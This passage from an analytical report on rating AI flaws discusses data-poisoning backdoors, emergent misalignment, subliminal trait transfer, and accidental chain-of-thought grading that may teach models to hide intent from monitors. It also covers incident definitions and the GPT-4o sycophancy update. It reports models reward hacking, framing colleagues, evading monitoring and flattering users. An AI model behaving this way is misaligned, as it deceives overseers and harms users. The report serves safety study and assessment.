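Detection has made some progress since then. Zanbaghi and colleagues proposed a method in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that it is 92.5 percent accurate on known sleeper agents. It may be less accurate on an unfamiliar kind of backdoor.

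### Narrow training, broad effects

Training data can also change a model's behavior in ways nobody intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security vulnerability. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of test tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

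The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They counted an answer as misaligned if another model, acting as judge, rated it harmful. On eight selected questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, up from 0 percent before fine-tuning. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50 percent.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up on the intent the examples imply. An auditor who read only the answers couldn't have told which of the two insecure-code datasets was harmful.

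*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the spread of misalignment beyond the training examples. A model can fit the examples by becoming misaligned in general or only in the narrow area they cover. The general version fits the examples better and is less sensitive to disturbances, so ordinary training tends to produce it.

These experiments supply an effect rate, but it depends on how the model is questioned. The researchers chose the eight questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world, which few customers ask. The rate also rose when the researchers asked for answers formatted as code, like the training data. Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model can do in practice.

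A single overall rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehavior are common. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom studied open models that learned to cheat on coding tests during training, with no planted trigger. In the run with the highest overall misalignment score, 14.8 percent, the rate was 71 percent on a test called Frame Colleague, 4.4 percent on Betley and colleagues' questions and 3 percent on a test of whether the model disrupts monitoring. Another model that learned to cheat scored 2.3 percent overall. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise describes models with the same rate on the eight standard questions but different patterns of misbehavior. An office assistant that frames colleagues and one that gives bad advice need different severity ratings even if their average rates are the same.

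Remedies for emergent misalignment can reduce it without removing it. According to Betley and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure for the effect to appear, and that a modest amount of further training on benign examples notably reduced it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies, including mixing in benign data and training on it afterwards. They lowered the overall rate of misalignment, and the models could then pass standard tests, but misalignment came back when a prompt resembled the original training data. A developer who applies a remedy, repeats the eight questions and sees no bad answers may have made the flaw harder to detect while leaving much of it in place.

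### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The poisoned examples so far contain something an inspector could object to, such as gibberish or insecure code. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used examples with no such content. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named owls more than 60 percent of the time when asked for its favorite animal, up from 12 percent.

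Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers. The teacher was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of aligned teachers. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school math problems, and the researchers kept only the correct and harmless-looking ones, the student's rate was about 8 percent.

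This is called subliminal learning, and it normally works only if teacher and student started from the same or a closely matched model. Cloud and colleagues prove that when the two share a starting point and the teacher is then changed slightly, one small enough training step toward imitating the teacher can't move the student away from the teacher's change, and will almost always move it closer. The numbers had no effect when the researchers put them in the prompt instead of the training data. A planted memory, by contrast, influences the model only as text in the prompt.

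The findings most useful for rating a flaw concern how far it can spread and how easily it can be detected. Developers routinely train new models on the output of older ones, so a flaw could spread beyond the users of the model that first had it. Neither human inspection nor a language-model judge reliably found traces of the trait in the data. Harmful data written in ordinary language can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed.

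The effect rates are less useful because the researchers reworded the misalignment test questions to resemble the training tasks, which probably raised the rates. They also don't know whether training on benign data would reverse the effect.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general subliminal learning is. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the model's original weights. In their experiments, subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 percent when given none. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9 percent.

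This is a serious objection to assuming that a major developer's full training run would pass on traits in this way. It matters less for the many companies that adapt open models with LoRA. Later work also found subliminal learning when all the weights of a small model were trained, although the effect usually disappeared as training continued.

### Clean data that creates a backdoor

In that later work, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that clean data can make poisoned data more effective. The name refers to homeopathy's claim that dilution strengthens a remedy.

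In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote number lists for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then trained a fresh copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. This copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

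The pattern also appeared without subliminal learning. In the table, each percentage is for prompts or images that contain the trigger.

| Poisoned data | Behavior measured | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking teacher | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | Answers as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading rule | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
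| Mislabeled handwritten digits | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The grading experiment kept the dataset at 970 examples, so the model with the higher misalignment rate was trained on only a fifth as many poisoned examples. The untrained model's misalignment rate was 4.3 percent.

More training doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained on the poisoned number lists alone for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture, the model still gave no German answers. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the rate of German answers to at most 4 percent.

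Their explanation is that Michael's name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so training could link German to either one. The link tends to form with the task, which is a much stronger signal than a name. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German stays hidden. The clean lists contain the same task but no sign of the German-speaking teacher, so only the name predicts the difference.

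Clarke and colleagues express this as a formula for the fraction *L* of the teacher's behavior that a prompt with the trigger brings out:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

*p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.03. As the formula predicts, the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions. But the formula doesn't explain why another small model learned the backdoor from about 50,000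 poisoned lists with no clean data.

Suppose a company finds the 5,000 lists in data from a contractor. It trains a test model on them, asks it ordinary questions, measures an effect rate of zero and closes the report. Another team then combines the lists with 100,000 ordinary ones for the next training run, and the released model has a backdoor. The poisoned data has not changed, and the test was accurate for the data the company tested, but the rating is wrong for the model that customers use.

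A rating of poisoned data should therefore name the training mixture and the model it applies to, and the test needs repeating when either changes. The better test is to train on the full mixture with and without the suspect data, then compare the two models on prompts that contain the likely trigger. This test is expensive for a large model and still fails if nobody guesses the trigger. Microsoft's 2023 rule requires a reporter to show an effect on the final model, which is the right thing to test, but a reporter who has only the poisoned data can't do that.

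An old rating could also be too high, since Souly and colleagues' backdoor weakened with further clean training. This does not conflict with Clarke and colleagues' result, because they mixed clean and poisoned data in a single training run, while Souly and colleagues added clean training after the model had learned the backdoor. These studies provide no evidence that ordinary clean training would make a dormant backdoor active in a finished model. Still, a test result applies to the version tested, and an update can make it out of date.

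### Whether small models and artificial triggers matter

These results may not apply to the assistants people use. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights, and Clarke and colleagues' language models had 4 and 8 billion. Clarke and colleagues point out that their models were small and that they constructed their own datasets. One of the behaviors studied, a chatbot answering Michael in German, causes no financial loss. Commercial models also go through much longer post-training, which gives more chances to weaken or expose a flaw.

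A model's large size alone is a weak reason to expect fewer of these flaws. The number of documents needed for the gibberish backdoor stayed about the same while models grew roughly twentyfold. Emergent misalignment was more common in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, both commercial products that are now old, and it was nearly absent in weaker models. Neither trend shows what happens in today's largest models.

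Ordinary training practices can also create triggers. In Clarke and colleagues' grading experiment, the trigger was an inoculation prompt, a safety measure that openly asks for bad behavior during training so that the model won't show it elsewhere. A similar prompt that the model had never seen brought out misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the untrained model. A developer could also create a trigger by accident when training one model on the outputs of several specialists. If only the finance specialist has a bad trait, the subject of finance could become the trigger, and tests on other subjects would miss the trait.

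The objection is strongest against the percentages. An effect rate of 72 percent for Qwen3-8B is almost no guide to the rate in a commercial assistant, and a rater without measurements from the affected system should use a wide range. The objection applies less to the findings on persistence and detectability, because they show ways a test can miss a flaw, and a tester can check for each one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes a similar position on the company's own models. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but lists among its limitations that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

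## Training runs that graded the model's reasoning by mistake

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed a mistake in training their commercial models. Automated graders had seen the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which both companies had meant to keep out of grading. The mistake may have taught the models to leave signs of misbehavior out of that reasoning. Unlike the poisoning experiments, it involved no attacker. It would hurt people only if a model later misbehaved and nobody noticed.

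### Why developers read a model's reasoning

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a task. Developers often have another model, called a monitor, read it for signs of misbehavior. In one experiment, OpenAI gave coding agents a partly written program and told them to make all its tests pass. Some tried to cheat the tests, and a monitor that could read the agents' reasoning, actions and final answers was very good at flagging these attempts.

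The reasoning helps a monitor interpret actions that can be ambiguous. If an agent deletes a failing test, the test may have been out of date. But if the agent has just written that it can't fix the program and will remove the test instead, the monitor can tell that this wasn't the reason.

Grading the reasoning can spoil this evidence. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each of the model's attempts at a task, called episodes, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can raise its score by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI has seen the second result. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes a passage reporting that optimizing the reasoning directly leaves some misbehavior in place and "can cause a model to hide its intent".

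A model with this flaw doesn't necessarily misbehave more. The flaw causes harm only if the model attempts something harmful, its reasoning leaves this out, and every other safeguard misses it. The natural effect rate is therefore the share of harmful attempts that the reasoning would have revealed if not for the training mistake. Nobody can measure this rate directly in ordinary use, because it counts attempts that the monitor missed.

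### Anthropic's error and its repetition

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. A technical error had given the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

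Scoring code that had access to the reasoning would still ignore it if the code only compared the final answer with the correct one. But in some cases the code included preference models, which estimate how good a response is, and these could have given a response a lower score because of the content of its reasoning.

Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. In one reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it wasn't hiding useful information in the exact wording. Another test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a side task to complete without being detected. In runs with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0 percent for earlier models to about 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. The error could have caused this increase, but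 Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors.

Anthropic assessed this error together with others in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not believe the errors posed significant safety risks at this model's level of capability, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* addresses the second half of that verdict. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, describes three incidents. In the first, graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on whether to avoid this. In the second, a technical error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. The third was the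 error in the April report. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the earlier Opus 4.6 error.

Redwood roughly estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8 percent of examples exposed the chain of thought, a sample that size would almost certainly have included at least one. But Anthropic later estimated the share for Opus 4.6 at only 0.2 percent, and at that rate 100 examples have an 18 percent chance of including one. A reviewer would need about 1,500 for a 95 percent chance. Redwood also suggests automatically changing the reasoning while leaving the rest of the episode alone, then checking whether the score changes.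 This method scales better than manual inspection.

Redwood also partly defends Anthropic, saying that the company's argument that its models are safe doesn't depend much on reading their reasoning, so protecting that reasoning wasn't a top priority. Redwood doesn't treat these incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake, but OpenAI later found that it had made it too.

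### How OpenAI assessed the damage

OpenAI disclosed the errors on May 7. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool. OpenAI found the errors by checking past training runs with a system it had built to detect graded reasoning automatically.

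OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its assessment, and Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the tests. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI first compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable difference. As a baseline, it compared pairs of graders that couldn't see the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. Those pairs agreed about as often as the graders in the first comparison. This makes a large effect unlikely, but the comparison can't detect a small one. If two graders that can't see the reasoning normally disagree 3 percent of the time, as the reviewer thinks plausible, an extra 1 percent caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed.

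OpenAI next tracked the models' monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn about a model's behavior, and found that it stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so there is no direct comparison for that model.

Finally, OpenAI tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. In several experiments, it applied various amounts of grading, none of which was enough to change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the mistake had affected in any released model. This is good evidence about the properties OpenAI tested, but a model might learn to drop a rare, incriminating remark much faster than it learns to sound confident.

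OpenAI concluded that substantial effects were unlikely but did not rule them out. The reviewer mostly agrees, but describes a harmful case that would fit all the published results. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the score only in those. The average grade would barely change. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, so the monitorability score would stay the same.

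Such episodes would make up 15 in every million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). That share is small, but the training run was enormous, perhaps ten trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models process) by the reviewer's guess. If seeing the reasoning changed even 1 percent of the affected grades, about 1.5 billion tokens of training would have carried the wrong incentive. OpenAI keeps the run's real size secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly.

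### What the 80 percent means

The reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removes 80 percent of the "negative update" they would otherwise have made about the risk of deploying the affected models. The figure refers to a change in the reviewer's opinion. It doesn't mean that the models are 80 percent safe, or that there is an 80 percent chance the training did no damage.

Suppose someone puts the chance of serious harm from a model at 1 in 1,000, and learning of the mistake would by itself lead them to double that to 2 in 1,000. Evidence that removes 80 percent of the increase brings the estimate down to 1.2 in 1,000. The reviewer gives neither the original estimate nor the size of the increase, so the 80 percent can't be converted into a severity band. Another person could accept the same figure and still consider the mistake far more serious.

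The reviewer gives one probability, a tentative 3 percent chance that the training made the models suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things. Even then, the reviewer expects that an attempt to do something damaging would probably still show in the reasoning. The suppression would do more to hide evidence that the model had a bad goal. OpenAI might then miss a warning and train later models on the model's output, and those models could pick up the same problem.

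How convincing the assessment is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Its staff told the reviewer that the grader was unlikely to behave as in the harmful case, but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer finds the assessment very reasonable if the missing information favors OpenAI, and "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI chose what to publish to persuade readers. Before publishing, OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. A severity rating for a flaw like this should therefore state which evidence outsiders could check.

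### Later findings

Anthropic returned to the subject in its August risk report. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes new estimates of the share of training episodes in which the reasoning leaked:

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

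The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8 percent, but the two may not measure the same thing. The August figures count only leaked episodes that Anthropic later trained on, and they are lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone.

Its view of the damage also changed. In April it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, by August it believed the leaks had substantially damaged its ability to monitor that model, as reflected in the SHADE-Arena results, but it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. A rater who had treated "unknown" as "none" in April would have rated the flaw too low.

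Both companies have changed their practices. Anthropic's new controls are meant to keep leaks below 0.1 percent of episodes, according to Webull. That would be far lower than 2.7 percent, but the rate of the small Opus 4.6 error that Redwood described was already less than a tenth of the target. The day after its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was improving real-time detection, safeguards against accidental grading, tests of monitorability and internal checks.

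Models' reasoning has also become less dependable for other reasons. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide things. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

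This makes the damage from the accidents harder to isolate. If a new model's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, the cause could be accidental grading, ordinary reinforcement learning or training on an older model's output. Redwood's reviewer thinks the last two may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. As with poisoned data, it is better to train the model with and without the flaw and compare the results, as OpenAI apparently did for GPT-5.4 Instant.

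### One rating or two

A rating of these errors could describe the damage to the affected models, or the weakness in the developer's process that let the errors happen. The two respond to different evidence:

| | Damage to the models | Weakness of the process |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much harder is it to catch these models misbehaving? | How likely is the developer to make such errors and miss them? |
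| Evidence for a higher rating | More success at secret tasks in SHADE-Arena | Repeated leaks over several models |
| Evidence for a lower rating | Little change in grades or monitorability | Reliable detection before training |
| Remedy | Retrain or replace the model | Change the checks and who is responsible for them |

OpenAI's tests deal almost entirely with whether the mistake damaged the models. Even if they had proved that the models were unharmed, the company would still have trained several models without noticing that graders could see their reasoning. Its automatic detector makes a repeat less likely but doesn't repair any model already released.

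The two ratings can differ widely, as they do for another Anthropic mistake. A dataset for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was meant to teach the model to admit misbehavior, but because of a bug it also taught the model to misbehave. According to thezvi, Anthropic noticed, fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the dataset was introduced. The damage to the released models should therefore be close to zero. Anthropic's process let a serious error into a production training run, but also caught it in time.

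A single rating for each flaw does not account well for a weak process behind it. The process matters because it will probably produce more flaws, and a rater could estimate the harm from those and add it to the damage already done. But this future harm is attributable to the developer rather than to any one flaw. If Anthropic's three early incidents came from the same weakness, adding the expected future harm to each would count it three times. Leaving it out would produce three separate ratings, perhaps all Low, and hide that the problem kept coming back.

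Taking the higher of the two ratings doesn't work either. A customer deciding whether to replace a model needs to know about the damage, and a High rating based on the developer's process could lead them to replace a model that works as well as before. A regulator deciding whether to trust the developer's next safety assessment needs to know about the process. It's better to rate the damage separately for each model and give the developer a single process rating, updated when another incident occurs or a new check proves reliable.

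The damage rating must also account for how much the developer relies on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. Redwood says Anthropic's case for its models' safety depended much less on reading their reasoning. The same loss of monitorability would therefore remove more of OpenAI's protection than of Anthropic's.

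## What counts as a serious AI incident: the OECD, the EU and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. Under the OECD's definitions, the update was an AI hazard from the start and became an incident if it harmed anyone. The EU's definition of a serious incident would apply only after serious harm, and California's and New York's would probably never apply. All these definitions depend mainly on harm that has happened or could happen. The accidental grading of models' reasoning is not known to have harmed anyone, so it is a hazard at most.

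### The OECD's incidents and hazards

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definitions, which draw on more than 30 laws, standards and other frameworks. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
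- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" one of the same harms, and near misses count as hazards.

An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or serious harm in one of the other two categories. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to harm on that scale. The highest level, an AI disaster, disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

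Perset and Aranda clarify that health includes mental health, that harm to property includes financial loss, and that small incidents can add up to a serious one. The Relecloud entry is therefore a hazard while it sits in the CFO's assistant, and an incident occurs if the company loses money because of it. The loss counts even if the CFO made the decision, because indirect harm is included.

However, the definitions set no minimum probability. The OECD monitor labeled Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory a hazard, and the label would be the same whether a planted memory changed one answer in a thousand or every answer.

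### What the EU, California and New York require companies to report

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
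- serious harm to property or the environment

The list closely resembles the OECD's serious incident, but Article 3(49) has no equivalent of a hazard.

The word "indirectly" brings in behavioral flaws here too. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on the reporting duty in September 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the guidance covers when an AI system counts as an indirect cause. Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident.

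Article 73 applies only to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and policing but doesn't normally include a general chatbot. Article 55(1)(c) separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Freshfields points out that the draft guidance doesn't address this requirement.

A voluntary code of practice gives these developers some more detail. Its signatories agree to identify, assess and reduce systemic risks, partly by reporting incidents (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). The code's safety chapter names four high-risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

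California's SB 53 sets a much higher bar. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
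- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

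Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt, and that category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Accidentally grading a model's reasoning wouldn't qualify by itself, because the law requires the model to have deceived its developer.

Both states considered broader definitions. In California, amendments narrowed some categories to events that actually result in harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's original RAISE Act counted the theft of a model or a critical failure of its controls as an incident if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators then repealed that version. Its replacement, described in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), largely copies California's definition but gives developers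 less time to report.

| Law | What can count before harm occurs | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Possibly a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days at most | August 2, 2026, in the original timetable |
| California SB 53 | Deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Deception of the developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 1, 2027 |

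### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had updated it several times with further post-training. That training included reinforcement learning that combined several scores, called reward signals, whose relative weights shape how the model behaves.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

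OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in its release process measured it. The company weighed the favorable results against the testers' impressions and released the update.

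The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. People often like it when someone agrees with them, so a more sycophantic model can get better ratings. The safety tests that could block a release also fit poorly, because they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the people at risk here were ordinary users asking for advice.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the model's replies. When one user said they had stopped taking medication to pursue a spiritual journey, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them, according to Ynet's *'We messed up': OpenAI panics over GPT-4o’s overly obedient behavior*. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took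 about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. It had used tests of problems like hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, but these problems, along with unreliability and a bad personality, can now block a launch. OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, a trial with volunteers.

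Lawsuits later alleged far worse harm from GPT-4o. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) summarizes seven California cases, which allege that the chatbot caused or contributed to four suicides, other psychological harm and financial ruin. By February 2026 OpenAI was retiring the model, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

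The lawsuits concern GPT-4o generally, not just the April update, which was live for about five days. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, have also sued OpenAI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* dates his death to April 11, two weeks before the update, so the update can't have caused it, though an earlier version of GPT-4o may have contributed. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him to seek help, according to the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025).

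A rater therefore has to decide whether the flaw is the sudden increase in sycophancy in April or a milder tendency that GPT-4o may have had for much longer. The April flaw was probably more intense but brief, while the milder one could have influenced far more conversations, including those in the lawsuits.

### Classifying the update on three dates

None of the three laws' reporting duties applied in April 2025. The table shows how each definition would have classified the April update if the duties had been in force and had covered ChatGPT.

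| Definition | Release, April 25 | After the rollback | After someone alleges it led to a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Hazard, arguably a serious one | Hazard, unless someone was harmed | Serious incident if the update contributed to the death |
| EU, Article 3(49) | No serious incident | No serious incident, unless someone was seriously harmed | Serious incident if the update contributed; reportable once that is reasonably likely |
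| California and New York | No critical safety incident | No critical safety incident | Probably still none |

The classifications for April 25 assume that nobody had yet been hurt. If ChatGPT's approval led a user to stop taking medication that evening, and the user became ill, an AI incident had already happened under the OECD's definition. But OpenAI hadn't yet recognized the problem, and nobody could have connected the illness to a reward signal. The label a rater can justify on a given day may therefore be too low.

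The rollback sharply reduced the risk of further harm, but it doesn't change the OECD label. If the release harmed no one, it is still a near miss because it could have hurt someone. A rater who wants to show that the danger has mostly passed needs a separate measure of current risk.

When someone alleges a death, the main question is whether the model caused it. Under the EU's rules, the provider is the first to judge whether a causal link is reasonably likely, and a company facing a lawsuit has a strong reason to say it isn't. Under California's rules, the closest category is loss of control that causes a death. That category may not fit, because OpenAI was able to replace the model in about a day, though a lawyer could argue that a model behaving contrary to its developer's wishes is out of control. One death is also far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. OpenAI hasn't published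 how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o, so California's rules might not cover the model.

In one entry in the OECD's own monitor, an allegation becomes a finding. *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025) begins by saying that reports and lawsuits "allege" harm. Its AI-generated explanation then says that an unspecified ChatGPT update led to three confirmed deaths and that the lawsuits further confirm the link, although a lawsuit shows only that someone has made a claim.

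### How incident databases record severity

Databases of past incidents could help raters by showing how much harm similar flaws have caused. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harms and near harms, and its staff later annotate them in more detail. One of its two classification schemes comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) counts 70 fields in the CSET scheme, including the AI system, the organizations involved, the date and the type of harm. The other scheme has 18 fields and focuses on why the system failed.

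Perset and colleagues propose a shorter form for the OECD, with 29 fields. Seven are mandatory, including severity (from hazard to disaster), the type of harm and how the AI system is related to the incident. People filing a report can describe the system as a direct cause or a contributing factor, which suits behavioral flaws. Fields for the number of people affected and the financial loss are optional, and no field records how often the system misbehaves. The OECD monitor's existing severity field mostly concerns physical harm, so the loss from a bad cloud contract would fit poorly.

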